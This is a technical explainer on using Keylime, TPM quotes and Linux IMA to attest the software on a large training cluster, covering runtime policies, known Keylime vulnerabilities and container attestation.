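Enrolment can also deliver a secret, such as the key to an encrypted data store. Schear and colleagues split the key into two parts, U and V, which are both needed to recover it. The operator picks a random string V as long as the key K and computes U = K ⊕ V, where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever two bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, if K is 1011 and V is 0110, then U is 1101. The operator sends U to the node and V to the verifier, which passes V to the node only if the node's evidence is good. The node then computes U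 ⊕ V, which is 1101 ⊕ 0110 in this example, and gets 1011 back. It keeps U in the TPM's storage but discards V, so it has to pass a check again after every reboot to recover the key.

The verifier must also send V to the right machine. The node creates a temporary key pair, and its TPM signs a hash of the public key together with the verifier's random number. The signature shows the verifier that the key came from the machine with the enrolled TPM, so the verifier encrypts V with that key.

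### One complete check

By default, Keylime's verifier contacts each node (the pull model), but nodes can contact the verifier instead (the push model). The example node finished booting at 09:00, and the verifier checks it at 09:05.

1. The verifier sends a request to the agent. Keylime's interface documentation gives its contents as a random string of 20 letters and digits, a mask that selects PCRs and, optionally, the line of the IMA log to start from. Each binary digit of the mask stands for one register, so 0x7ff selects PCRs 0 to 10. There are about 7 × 10^35 possible strings, too many for anyone to prepare quotes in advance.
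2. The agent passes the string and the mask to the TPM, which returns a signed quote. The agent adds the PCR values, the boot log and the IMA log.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the attestation key from enrolment and confirms that the quote contains the string it just sent.
4. It replays the boot log against the boot registers and applies a separate policy to the events in it. Keylime's overview recommends this over a list of fixed PCR values, which changes with every update to the firmware, bootloader or kernel.
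5. It recomputes the digest of each IMA record and replays the records until it reaches the signed value of PCR 10.
6. It looks up each record in the runtime policy, which the operator makes and keeps current. A record passes if the list has its path with the same hash, if an approved key signed the file, or if the operator has excluded the path.
7. If every record passes, the node stays in good standing. The verifier waits for a set interval and asks again, starting from the first record it has not yet checked.

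At 09:05, all 640 records in the log pass. At 10:00 the job starts, and within seconds the kernel adds records for the interpreter and the many libraries that PyTorch loads. In an earlier version of Keylime, such a burst of records could make the verifier's running hash stop matching PCR 10, so a healthy machine failed attestation. Red Hat, whose Linux distribution includes Keylime, closed its report of the bug with a fix in May 2023.

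### A failure and its consequences

At 13:20 an engineer investigating a slow network link copies a tracing library, libnettrace.so, to the host, then runs one of the image's network tests with the library loaded. IMA records the test program and the library and extends PCR 10 for each.

The verifier's next request returns these two records. The signature is valid, the random string matches, and replaying the log produces the quoted value, so the evidence is genuine. The test program passes because it is in the runtime policy, but the library is not in the policy, and one such record is enough to fail the node.

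Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* page shows the verifier's messages from a similar test with an unlisted script. The verifier counted 781 good records and one file missing from its list, marked the agent as failed and stopped polling it. It separately counts listed files with the wrong hash, invalid signatures, and records whose digest does not match their contents. These counts help an investigator, because a bad record digest suggests that someone tampered with the log, while an unlisted file more often means that someone installed something.

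Deleting libnettrace.so does not repair the node, because its record stays in the log and in PCR 10. The operator can add the library's hash to the runtime policy or reboot the host to start a new log. The operator should save the log and a fresh quote before rebooting, because a reboot erases the evidence. The kernel keeps adding records after the failure, but the verifier no longer collects them.

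When a check fails, the verifier sends a revocation message but does not stop the training job. The message's effect depends on what receives it. Agents on other machines can respond by changing their local rules so that the failed host can no longer reach them. The verifier can also post the message to a web address that the operator sets. Schear and colleagues connected the 2016 version to Puppet, which configures servers, and Vault, which stores secrets. Puppet stopped giving the failed machine new configuration data. Vault cut off the machine's access and replaced every key the machine had been able to read.

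On the example cluster, the operator could have the shared file system block the host and the scheduler remove it from the job. Losing one host can halt the other 4,095, so this would be a drastic response to a tracing library. Keylime lets operators assign severity levels to failures, and it would make sense to have a person review an unlisted file first and reserve the automatic cut-off for signs of forgery.

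An intruder with administrator rights could also stop the agent, so that the verifier gets no answer. The verifier retries a limited number of times, depending on Keylime's retry and timeout settings. After that, the operator has to treat the missing answer as a failure, or an intruder could avoid every check by stopping the agent.

### The threat model and what follows from it

Keylime's documentation defines a successful attack as one that makes the verifier report the wrong outcome, whether by passing a bad node or failing a good one. False failures count because other systems may act on them, and the disruption can spread across the network.

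The threat model assumes an attacker who controls the network and the node's files and memory, and who can change messages between the agent and the TPM. It also assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the verifier, the registrar, the tenant tool, the TPM, the firmware or the kernel, and cannot break the cryptography.

On a real machine, the boundary between the node's memory and the kernel is hard to defend. IMA records a hostile kernel module before it runs, but an intruder who takes over the kernel through a bug, without loading a file, leaves no record. Keylime cannot detect this from the log, so the operator has to patch the kernel promptly and leave out modules that the nodes do not need.

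Even with an intact kernel, the TPM does not check which program sends it a digest. Any program with sufficient rights can extend PCR 10 and append a matching record to the log. In the toy arithmetic, the tampered interpreter had the digest 45, the approved one had 46, and PCR 10 ended at 30. If the intruder now extends PCR 10 with 46 and appends a record for the approved interpreter, the register moves to 39, because 3046 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 39. The longer log replays correctly, but the node still fails because the log still contains the record with the digest 45.

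Extra records therefore cannot hide a bad file, and according to Keylime's documentation they should not matter when the aim is to detect unauthorised changes. They matter more to an auditor who wants proof that a particular version of train.py ran, because any privileged program could have added a record with the right hash. The auditor can more reliably check for other versions. If the IMA policy covers the file and the log contains only the approved hash, no other version was opened from disk under that rule.

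A record also describes a file as it was when the kernel measured it, and Keylime's documentation says that the log cannot guarantee the file's current state. If someone replaces a library at 11:00 and no program loads it until 15:00, the node passes every check in between. A read-only file system with a root hash closes this gap for the operating-system image.

The project also excludes some attacks from its scope, including those that exploit a badly written policy or a deficiency in the information that IMA and the boot log provide. For example, when the tcb policy leaves an ordinary user's train.py out of the log, the node passes, and by the project's definition Keylime has worked correctly. This limit is reasonable for the developers, who write neither the kernel's log nor the operator's rules. A pass means that the verifier found no measured file outside the approved list.

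*PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client applications, cites a study that found five ways for an attacker to escape detection by continuous checking with Keylime and IMA. According to *PRA-TLS*, generating policies automatically as the software changes mitigates these weaknesses, but the method still depends on continuous online monitoring.

### A virtual TPM in a rented machine

The threat model assumes the attacker can't reach the TPM, but a rented virtual machine's TPM usually runs on the provider's host, next to the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Whoever controls that host can make the virtual TPM sign any PCR values. According to Keylime's documentation, the customer is in effect trusting the provider's entire infrastructure. That includes the provider's staff and its software, including the hypervisor. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using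 e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) counted 428 known vulnerabilities in Xen, 154 in VMware's hypervisor and 111 in KVM over the previous decade.

Schear and colleagues addressed this in 2016. They assumed a "semitrusted" provider, an honest organisation in which an intruder or a rogue administrator might still control some racks. A virtual machine could request a deep quote, in which the host's physical TPM signed a hash of the virtual TPM's quote along with measurements of the host. The provider would publish a signed list of approved hypervisor versions. A customer could then check that the hypervisor was the one the provider had committed to running everywhere, though not that it was harmless. This would make it harder to target one customer with a doctored version.

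Keylime's developers never extended deep quotes beyond the older TPM 1.2 standard, and the virtual TPMs in most hypervisors today do not link back to a hardware chip. Without that link, customers can only check that a quote comes from the provider's virtual TPM. Google Cloud, for example, lets them fetch a virtual machine's endorsement key over an authenticated connection. This rules out an impostor, but customers must still trust the provider.

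Narayanan and colleagues built a prototype with Keylime in which the customer trusts AMD instead of the cloud provider. The virtual TPM runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory an AMD processor encrypts and shields from the host. It runs at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system, so an intruder in the guest cannot reach it either. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the TPM's public endorsement key, and the customer checks this report before relying on any quote. The virtual TPM keeps no state across reboots, which protects it from tampering with stored data but makes a fixed inventory of endorsement keys unworkable.

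Keylime has no specific support for confidential virtual machines, and its documentation warns that many of them still depend on a component that the provider controls.

Renting whole physical servers is another way to get a hardware TPM. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a system in which the customer runs the Keylime verifier. Each new server starts in an isolated network, the "airlock", and joins the customer's other machines only after passing a check. Allocating and setting up a server took about three minutes, and attestation added roughly 25% to the setup time. The customer still trusts the provider for physical security and availability. The paper also noted that no standard method existed at the time for attesting the firmware of GPUs and network cards to an outside party, which is a serious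 gap for a training node.

A TPM emulator that runs on the node as an ordinary program is weaker than any of these arrangements, because an intruder with administrator rights could read its keys. Keylime's developers tell users not to run one in production.

### Attacks on Keylime itself

The threat model also assumes that nobody has taken over the verifier or the registrar. On a real cluster, both are ordinary servers and valuable targets. Anyone who controls the verifier can report all 4,096 hosts as healthy, or fail them all at once. According to Keylime's *Rest API’s* page, the verifier also creates, by default, the certificate authority whose keys and certificates the verifier, the registrar and the tenant tool use to identify themselves. The 2016 design limits the damage somewhat, because the verifier holds only one half of any secret meant for a node.

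GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keylime package*, a public list of the project's known vulnerabilities, has four separate entries for 2025 and 2026:

| Published | Part | Flaw | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Registrar | After an upgrade to 7.12.0, the registrar could fail on data that an older version had stored | Version 7.12.1 |
| November 2025 | Registrar | A different TPM could take over an existing agent's identifier | Updates from Linux distributors, including Fedora's move to 7.14.1 |
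| February 2026 | Registrar | Versions 7.12.0 to 7.13.0 did not require a client certificate | Versions 7.12.2 and 7.13.1 |
| May 2026 | Verifier, push model only | Versions 7.14.0 and 7.14.1 used a fixed value in place of the random number | Version 7.14.2 |

The identifier flaw is another instance of the enrolment problem, in Keylime's own code. Red Hat rated the fix Important in *RHSA-2025:23210* (2025). An operator can also detect the substitute TPM by comparing endorsement keys with an inventory, since the substitute has a different key.

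The missing certificate check received the highest severity score of the four, 9.4 out of 10. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026), anyone who could reach the registrar over the network could list agents, read their public keys and delete agents. The private keys stayed in the TPMs, so the flaw did not let anyone forge a quote. On the example cluster, an attacker would most likely have used it to disrupt checking by removing hosts from the register. Restricting network access to the registrar limits the harm from this kind of flaw even before a fix is available.

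The fixed value in the verifier removed the protection against replayed quotes, and correcting it took one line of code. OSV's *GHSA-q8w6-w55c-ccv5* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, estimates that an intruder with administrator rights on a node could have hidden a compromise for about 8 to 33 minutes under default settings. Each quote includes the TPM's clock reading, which kept this period short by limiting each saved quote to one use.

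LinuxSecurity (2026) lists Fedora's February update to 7.14.1 as correcting both the identifier flaw and the missing certificate check. That version also contained the fixed value, so operators who updated promptly and used the push model needed another update three months later.

An older entry, from 2022, concerns unhandled errors in the verifier that could leave a node listed as correctly attested when no checks were taking place. The project has fixed that bug, but a dashboard that shows only the last result could still list a node as attested after a process crashes or a connection is lost. An operator should therefore also monitor the time of each node's last successful check and raise an alarm when it is older than a few polling intervals.

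## Deciding which code counts as approved

The example node failed its check after 13:20 because the runtime policy did not include the hash of libnettrace.so. The check did not examine what the library does, and a harmful library would have passed if someone had added its hash. The operator therefore has to decide where the policy's entries come from and who may add them.

Each policy entry is a reference value, a hash or signing key known in advance to belong to approved software. If an operator clears an alarm by copying the unfamiliar hash from the failed host's log into the policy, without first confirming where the file came from, the host will pass only because the check now compares the file with itself.

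### Four sources of reference values

The most direct method is to hash the files of an image before any host starts from it. Keylime's keylime-policy tool does this when the operator points it at a directory containing the unpacked image. A separate option reads the initial ramdisks, which hold the programs that Linux runs before it mounts the main disk. A match proves that the host loaded the same bytes the build produced, but not that the build was clean, because an intruder who controls the build server can add files before the tool hashes them. Legitimate files that appear after the build, such as a GPU driver module that a host compiles for its own kernel, cause false alarms.

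Operators can also import hashes from a Linux distributor's package repository. The keylime-policy tool can read a local or remote repository of RPM packages, the format used by Fedora and Red Hat, without installing anything. According to Keylime's documentation, this can take a long time, especially if the repository lacks the optional filelists-ext metadata file. A match proves that the distributor published a file with this hash at this path. Repositories also contain compilers, debuggers and network tools, so a training host that runs one of these will pass unless the operator trims the list. Files that researchers install with pip, Python's package installer, will fail, as will files that an installation script edits.

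A third approach is to run a representative job on one trusted host and turn its IMA log into a list of approved files. The list includes files that no package contains, and little that the job doesn't need. But a match shows only that two machines loaded the same file. If an intruder has already altered files on the trusted host, those files become approved on all 4,096 hosts. The Keylime project therefore recommends creating the policy in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that never connects to the Internet.

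The recording also leaves out any code that the rehearsal didn't reach. Suppose the job loads a recovery library only when a write to storage fails, and no write fails during a two-hour rehearsal. If a write fails on the ninth day of training, the host loads the library and fails its next check while the job is trying to recover.

Finally, the verifier can accept any file that carries a valid signature from a trusted key. According to *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI*, Fedora 42 added an optional plugin to its package manager that attaches Fedora's signature to every file. With the ima-sig template, each log record then includes the signature, and the verifier needs only Fedora's public certificate to check it. Updated files come with new signatures, so updates cause no false alarms. An organisation can also sign its own code, and Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity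 subsystem* gives the commands for issuing a code-signing certificate from the organisation's own certificate authority.

A file's signature proves that the key holder signed its contents at some point, and it stays valid after a newer version replaces the file. Withdrawing trust from the key would block the outdated version, but it would also make every other file that relies on the same key fail verification.

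| Source | What a match proves | What causes a false alarm | What passes but should not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built image | The build contained this file | Files that appear after the build | Anything an intruder added during the build |
| Package repository | The distributor published this file | Files from elsewhere, or edited on installation | Packaged tools that the host has no reason to run |
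| Recorded machine | The trusted host loaded this file | Code that the recording did not reach | Anything already wrong with that host |
| Trusted key | The key's holder signed this file | Unsigned files | Outdated versions and every other signed program |

Operators can combine these sources in one policy, but if the policy lists hashes for a file's path, the file must match one of them even if its signature is valid. A valid signature is enough only for a file at an unlisted path. Suppose an operator hashes the frozen image and then adds Fedora's certificate to save work on updates. Updated versions of the listed files will still fail until the operator adds their hashes. Meanwhile, the hosts can now run any Fedora-signed program at an unlisted path, including a debugger that the operator deliberately left out of the image.

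### Inside a runtime policy

A Keylime runtime policy is a JSON file, a text format of named fields. In shortened form, with invented hashes, one for the example node looks like this:

    {
      "digests": {
        "/usr/bin/python3.12": ["9f2c..."],
        "/opt/train/train.py": ["41d8...", "c07a..."]
      },
      "excludes": ["/var/log/.*"],
      "keyrings": { ".ima": ["5be1..."] },
      "ima-buf": { "kexec-cmdline": ["a36f..."] },
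      "verification-keys": "..."
    }

The digests field gives one or more hashes for each path, so an old and a new version of train.py can both pass while hosts switch over. The excludes field lists the paths that the verifier doesn't check.

A keyring is a set of keys that the Linux kernel holds in memory. IMA can record each key added to a keyring, and the keyrings field lists the approved keys. These additions matter because anyone who can add a key to the kernel's IMA keyring can make appraisal accept files they have signed. The verification-keys field holds the public keys that the verifier itself uses to check file signatures. The ima-buf field covers other data that IMA measures from memory, such as the command line of a kernel started with kexec.

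On a build server with the example image unpacked under /mnt/image, two commands create and sign such a policy:

    keylime-policy create runtime --rootfs /mnt/image \
        --ramdisk-dir /mnt/image/boot \
        --ima-measurement-list /dev/null \
        --excludelist excludes.txt --output policy.json

    keylime-policy sign runtime --runtime-policy policy.json \
        --keyfile policy-key.pem --output policy-signed.json

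According to Keylime's documentation, the tool reads the IMA log of the machine it runs on unless the operator names another file, and /dev/null serves as an empty one. Without the /dev/null option, the build server's own programs could end up in the training cluster's policy.

ManKier's copy of the tool's manual page, *keylime-policy*, also lists an option to merge new entries into an existing policy, which is more practical for small changes than rebuilding the whole list. Instructions for older versions may use separate scripts, which Red Hat removed from version 10 of its distribution (Red Hat, *drop old keylime policy related scripts*).

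The second command wraps the policy in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) envelope, a format that keeps a document and its signature together. If the operator doesn't supply a private key, the tool generates one and saves it in the current directory as keylime-ecdsa-key.pem. This is convenient for a trial, but on a shared build server it could let other users sign policies. The signing key should be on a separate machine from the build server, because an intruder who controls the server and has the key can alter a file and approve the change.

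### Every excluded path is unchecked code

The keylime-policy options --skip-path and --excludelist look alike but have opposite effects. With --skip-path, the tool doesn't hash the files in a directory, so the policy has no entries for them, and a host that loads one fails attestation unless something else in the policy approves it. With --excludelist, the verifier ignores the files in a directory, so a host can load any of them and still pass attestation.

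According to Keylime's documentation, a host does not fail when excluded files change. Operators usually exclude a directory for an ordinary reason, such as build output that changes every few minutes and triggers an alarm each time. The exclusion also covers any files added to the directory later, including programs, and a pass provides no information about them.

The entries are Python regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and they can easily match more than the operator intended. For example, /opt/lib.* matches everything in /opt/lib, but also /opt/libexec and /opt/library-old.

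The verifier ignores an excluded file, but the kernel still records it, so an investigator can find its hash in the log afterwards. A dont_measure rule in the IMA policy stops the kernel from recording the file at all. Kairos, a project for building fixed operating-system images, publishes a sample IMA policy with such a rule for overlay file systems, which most container software uses. A comment in the policy reads "when containers are used we almost always want to ignore them". On the example node, that rule would keep the Python interpreter, PyTorch and train.py out of the log, since all three are in the container.

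Operators can replace most exclusions with something narrower. If a directory should contain only data, they can mount it with the noexec option, and the kernel will refuse to run programs or map libraries from it, though an interpreter can still read and run a script stored there. If the directory has to contain programs, the build that produces them can add their hashes to the policy. For the exclusions that remain, a weekly list of log records that passed only because of an excluded path would show the operator what each exclusion lets through.

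### False alarms from updates

A false alarm can do damage when the response is automatic. In the bare-metal cloud that Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues built, Keylime detected a policy violation in under one second and revoked the affected server's network key. The whole process, including the other servers dropping their encrypted connections to it, took about three seconds. A healthy server would lose its connections just as quickly if it had a legitimate library that wasn't on the approved list.

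Software updates can make a machine fail attestation. When a package manager replaces a shared library and a program loads the new file, the kernel records a hash that isn't in the policy. Ruffin and colleagues tested Keylime and IMA on this problem in a 2025 case study that also found ways for an attacker to escape detection. According to *PRA-TLS*, their experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates can cause these failures and that generating policies dynamically mitigates them.

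Generating the policy automatically helps with updates because the policy can come from the same source as the new files. The verifier still has to receive the new policy before the hosts receive the files. If each host downloads updates directly from the distributor, the distributor determines when the files change, and the policy may arrive too late. Operators usually solve this with a mirror, a local copy of the repository. They copy new packages to the mirror, generate a policy from it, upload the policy to the verifier, and only then let the hosts install the packages.

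Generating the policy automatically is convenient but weakens security, because the policy approves whatever the update source delivers. If someone tampers with a package before it reaches the mirror, its hash still goes into the policy. Checking the distributor's signature on each package before generating the policy catches tampering between the distributor and the mirror, but not a compromise of the distributor itself.

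### A policy for a training cluster

Suppose the example cluster's operating-system image changes once a month, its GPU libraries and PyTorch once a week, and its research code 40 times a working day.

Hashing works best for the image because the operator builds and hashes it once, then installs it on 4,096 identical hosts. Installing a new image also requires a reboot, which starts a new log. If the image includes the GPU driver, the build should also compile the driver's kernel module so that the hosts never have to.

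For the weekly libraries, the mirror works if the vendor supplies RPM packages. Otherwise the operator can install the new version in a test copy of the container and hash the result. Accepting the vendor's signature would save this work, but it would also approve every older release the vendor signed, including any that the operator replaced because of a flaw.

Research code is the hard case. If the build server signs every version of train.py and the policy lists no hashes for it, merges require no policy updates and cause no false alarms. But every version ever signed with that key stays approved. After 250 working days, that is 10,000 versions, any of which would pass on any host. Changing the key monthly reduces the number to about 840, but a job that runs across a key change needs both keys. A hash list can be limited to the current version and the previous one.

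On hosts set aside for short experiments, a signature may be enough, since it shows that the code came through the team's own build server. For a long run that an auditor may later ask about, the policy should list the exact hashes. Keylime allows both on one cluster because each host has its own runtime policy. An ima-sig record contains the hash as well as the signature, so an auditor can still work out which version an experiment ran if the team kept a table of hashes and commits.

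Both methods work only if the IMA policy makes the kernel measure train.py. The built-in tcb policy does this only when the job runs as root.

### One change from commit to node

On the example cluster, a change to train.py before a long run goes through these steps:

1. At 14:00 a researcher merges the change.
2. At 14:03 the build server assembles the files for the job. The hosts cannot fetch them yet.
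3. At 14:06 another machine hashes the files and merges the result into the current policy, which now has two hashes for train.py. The path has to be the one that the kernel logs on the host, which for a file in a container may differ from the path the job uses.
4. At 14:08 a reviewer compares the new policy with the old one. The commit changed one file, so the difference should be one added hash. Any other difference means that the build did something the commit does not explain.
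5. At 14:10 the signing machine signs the policy, and the operator uploads it with Keylime's tenant tool.
6. At 14:12 the operator confirms that the verifier has the new policy for every host.
7. At 14:15 the hosts receive the files and the job starts. Each kernel records the new hash.
8. At 14:16 the verifier requests evidence again, finds the hash in the policy, and passes the host.
9. Once every host has switched, the operator removes the old hash.

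If step 7 happens before step 5, the hosts run a version whose hash the verifier doesn't have. Each host fails at its next check, so one mistimed release can fail all 4,096. The verifier stops polling a host once it has failed, and uploading the missing hash afterwards doesn't restart the polling. The operator has to put each host back under monitoring, and by then the revocation messages may already have cut the hosts off from storage.

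Removing the old hash too early in step 9 causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A host that restarts its job from the old files, perhaps because it was offline during the release, fails its next check. A recheck of the whole log would also fail any host that has not rebooted since running the old version. It is therefore safer to keep the old hash until the hosts reboot, although until then a host can return to the old version without failing.

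Another error begins at step 3. Suppose two researchers merge changes at nearly the same time, and both policy jobs start from version 17 of the policy. Each job adds its own hash and produces a version 18. The second upload replaces the first and drops its hash, so hosts that run the code with the missing hash fail attestation. Both policies have valid signatures, so checking signatures doesn't catch the mistake.

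A sequence number can stop someone from installing a stale policy, whether by accident or to restore an old permission. *PS-UIE* (2026), a design for controlling which programs may run in a confidential virtual machine, puts one, called an epoch, in each signed policy package. The package can also include the register value that the machine should have before installation, which ties the policy to the machine's current state. The signing options of keylime-policy don't include a sequence number, so on a Keylime cluster the operator would have to enforce the order of policies in the release process, for example by letting only one policy job run at a time.

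If releases run strictly one after another and each takes 15 minutes from merge to start, 40 changes would take ten hours, longer than most working days. A cluster that uses hashes for research code will have to release changes in batches, perhaps once an hour, or reserve the full procedure for long runs.

The operator should also keep every signed policy. A pass means only that the host matched the policy in force at the time of the check, so an auditor can't interpret it later without that policy. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes an extension that can replay past checks for an audit. It also allows "what if" attestation, which an operator could use to test a proposed policy on yesterday's evidence before enforcing it. This should catch many of the false alarms described above.

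### A baseline that tenants cannot override

So far, anyone who can get an entry into the policy can approve any file. On a cluster that many teams share, a researcher who is allowed to approve a new train.py could also approve a modified kernel module.

Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose a rule against this in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public review draft from two companies and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The draft concerns confidential computing, where hardware shields a program's memory from the machine's owner, but the rule doesn't depend on that hardware. The rule splits the reference values, or baseline, into two tiers. The platform vendor supplies the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring agents, and tenants supply the values for their own applications.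 Tenants cannot override the vendor's values, and any mismatch with the combined baseline is a failure.

The draft covers the case of a malicious insider with valid credentials for deploying software, who could otherwise install a tampered monitoring agent and approve its hash in the same step. To prevent this, the system that checks the evidence must reliably distinguish the two tiers, for instance by their signing keys.

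Keylime's runtime policy puts all the hashes in one digests field and doesn't record who supplied them, so an operator has to enforce the rule before merging. On the example cluster, the platform team would act as the vendor and sign its part with its own key. The merge job would reject any entry from a research team for a path in the operating-system image. It would also have to reject exclusions and verification keys from research teams. Otherwise, an exclusion of /usr/.* would let any modified library there pass, even though the platform team's hashes were unchanged.

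Under this rule, hosts that receive an urgent patch for a serious kernel flaw fail until the platform vendor publishes new values, and tenants can't approve the patch themselves. The draft's middle verdict, ALERT, logs a deviation without revoking trust, but it applies only to behaviour at run time, so software images can only pass or fail.

The rule also doesn't stop a dishonest platform team from approving any kernel it likes. That matters little to a company worried about one rogue researcher, but it matters to an outside auditor, because the company under audit usually employs both teams and holds both keys. For software the company uses unmodified, the auditor could compare the platform tier with hashes that the distributor and the GPU vendor publish. For a kernel the company built itself, the auditor would need the source code and a build process that produces identical bytes each time,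 to rebuild the kernel and compare the hashes.

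## Measuring code inside containers and on shared storage

On the example node, the Python interpreter, PyTorch and train.py are all in a container. Containers exist only in the software above the Linux kernel, as *Extending Kubernetes for Pods Integrity Verification* (Zaritto, Bravi and colleagues, 2026) points out. A container runtime starts ordinary processes and uses kernel features called namespaces to give them their own view of the system, including their own process numbers, network interfaces and file tree. It also puts them in a control group (cgroup), which limits the memory and processor time they can use.

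IMA therefore treats a process in a container like any other. The host and its containers share one log and one register, so the records of what they load are mixed together. Suppose the example node also runs a small container that collects GPU temperatures.

### Which container a record belongs to

Both containers have a Python interpreter at /usr/bin/python3.12, but different teams built them, so the hashes differ. The log gains two records:

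    10 <record digest> ima-ng sha256:9f2c... /usr/bin/python3.12
    10 <record digest> ima-ng sha256:b071... /usr/bin/python3.12

Neither record identifies its container. To avoid a false alarm, the operator approves both hashes for that path, so the training container could run the other team's interpreter and still pass. If both teams had started from the same base image, the hashes would match, the kernel would drop the second record as a duplicate, and the log would not show that a second container had run Python.

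Mixing containers' records also causes a privacy problem when several customers share a host. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a customer who wants to check one container needs everyone's records to reproduce PCR 10. Giving each container its own register would solve this, but a TPM has too few registers.

### What a path refers to

A container image is a stack of layers, each of which adds, replaces or deletes files. The runtime usually combines them with overlayfs, a file system that presents several directories as one and sends all writes to a separate top directory. Processes in the container see the combined directory rather than the individual layers.

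The log generally contains the path as the container sees it. In a test in *TPM-Based Continuous Remote Attestation and Integrity Verification for 5G VNFs on Kubernetes* (Bin Emran, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), a helper container's program appeared as /pause. A path exclusion for the host's /var/log therefore also covers /var/log in every container. Separate policies for the host and each container avoid this, but they require records that identify the container.

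Layers also affect the operator's reference values. If a base layer contains an old library with a known flaw and a later layer replaces it, an operator who hashes each layer separately approves both versions. The operator can avoid this by hashing the combined file tree, which contains only the version that the container can load.

### What the image digest covers

An image's digest is the hash of its manifest, which lists the hash of each layer. When the runtime downloads the image, it checks the layers against the manifest and unpacks them into directories on the host's disk. After that, the runtime does not normally check the unpacked files against the digest again. If someone with administrator rights then edits train.py in the unpacked layer, the runtime still reports the approved digest when the job starts.

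Some cloud services use "container attestation" to mean checks made before a container starts. According to Ferro and colleagues, Google's and Amazon's versions look for known vulnerabilities in the image and do not verify the container after deployment. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a pod, the group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts as a unit, by a hash of its specification. The hash goes into a quote from an Intel processor that runs the workload in a confidential virtual machine. The specification describes what the machine should start, so its hash does not change if someone later alters a file.

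The digest is still useful because it identifies the exact image to hash when making reference values. Zaritto and colleagues formally define how to compare those values with the IMA log. Let M be the set of hashes of all files in the image, and M* the set of hashes that IMA recorded for a container. The container passes if every recorded hash is also in M (M* ⊆ M). The two sets need not be equal, because a job rarely opens every file.

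This condition compares hashes without paths, so a container that runs one approved file in place of another still passes. A verifier should therefore compare the paths too. A container also fails the condition if IMA measures a file that the job wrote after starting, even if the file is legitimate.

### Labelling each record with its pod

Zaritto and colleagues solve the attribution problem with a new IMA template, ima-cgpath. It adds two fields to each record: the chain of processes that led to the measured one, and the path of its cgroup. Kubernetes builds the second field from its own identifiers:

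    /kubepods/<service class>/pod<pod identifier>/<container identifier>

The verifier can sort the records by pod and compare each group with that pod's own list. Because the record digest covers the new fields, nobody can relabel a record afterwards. However, the kernel copies the label from the process's current cgroup, and a host administrator can move processes between cgroups, so the labels are reliable only if the host also passes verification.

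Files shared by several pods are another difficulty. If two pods load the same library from a shared directory, IMA's usual per-file flag causes the kernel to record it only once, under the pod that loaded it first.

Bin Emran and colleagues applied the same idea to the core of a 5G telephone network, which runs as programs in Kubernetes pods. They rebuilt a method from a 2022 dissertation at the Politecnico di Torino, where Zaritto, Ferro and their colleagues work. Keylime's verifier received one approved list for the node and a separate one for each pod. A bad record from a registered pod makes only that pod untrusted, while a record from an unregistered pod makes the whole node untrusted.

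They ran it on a cluster of three servers, two of which hosted the pods and had hardware TPMs. All but one of the pods passed. In the one that failed, the verifier found four programs missing from the approved list:

| Program | How it got there |
| --- | --- |
| /bin/cat | A tester ran it by hand |
| /usr/bin/curl | A tester ran it by hand |
| /pause | Kubernetes started it as a helper |
| /bin/busybox | Kubernetes started it as a helper |

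So half of the findings were false alarms of the kind an incomplete list produces. The test also covered only programs in /usr/bin, to keep the log short. The verifier still reported /pause, which is outside that directory, and the paper does not explain why. A complete list for a full image would be a harder test.

Average processor use on the two servers rose by 0.044 and 0.002 percentage points when Keylime's agent was running. The baseline was the same server without the agent, so these figures probably leave out the processor time the kernel itself spends on hashing.

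After a pod fails, Kubernetes can replace it with a new pod that has a different identifier. The operator has to register that identifier before the verifier receives the new pod's first record, or the verifier will mark the whole node as untrusted.

Zaritto and colleagues timed their system on small desktop computers. It took 1.25 seconds to check one pod, while Keylime took 2.6 seconds to check a node. This comparison makes the new system look faster than it would be on a node with many pods, because each pod check needs its own TPM quote. At that rate, checking 40 pods in turn would take about 50 seconds, while one Keylime check covers every process on the node. Zaritto and colleagues suggest combining requests for pods on the same host.

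Thijsman and colleagues' modified Keylime for Kubernetes checks only the boot of each worker (a machine that runs pods). This check adds 10.28 seconds to the worker's start-up.

### A separate log for each container

Even with labels, every container's records go into one log. Kernel developers have long discussed an IMA namespace, which would give each container its own IMA rules and log. Replying to the 30-patch proposal *ima: Introduce IMA namespace*, Christian Brauner was "highly skeptical of the value of ~2500 lines of code". He wrote that people regularly asked for the feature but nobody seemed to care enough to see it through.

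A later attempt, *ima: Namespace IMA with audit support in IMA-ns* (Berger, 2023, version 15), attaches IMA namespaces to user namespaces, in which a process can have administrator rights without having them on the host. It supports only IMA's audit function, not measurement. The host's rules still apply inside each container, so nobody can avoid them by running a program in a temporary namespace. Berger noted that audit lines from a container look the same as those from the host.

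Linux has not adopted the patches. In March 2026, kernel developers were still debating the general interface for giving security modules their own namespaces, in a thread that includes Dr. Greg (2026), *LSM namespacing API*.

Measurement is harder to separate than auditing because the value of PCR 10 depends on the order of extensions. Suppose the training container and the temperature collector each keep a log of 100 records, and both extend PCR 10 directly. Each log preserves the order of its own records, but neither shows how the two sequences interleaved. There are about 9 × 10^58 possible interleavings, too many for a verifier to find the right one by trial. According to Ferro and colleagues, the namespace design disables PCR extension for this reason.

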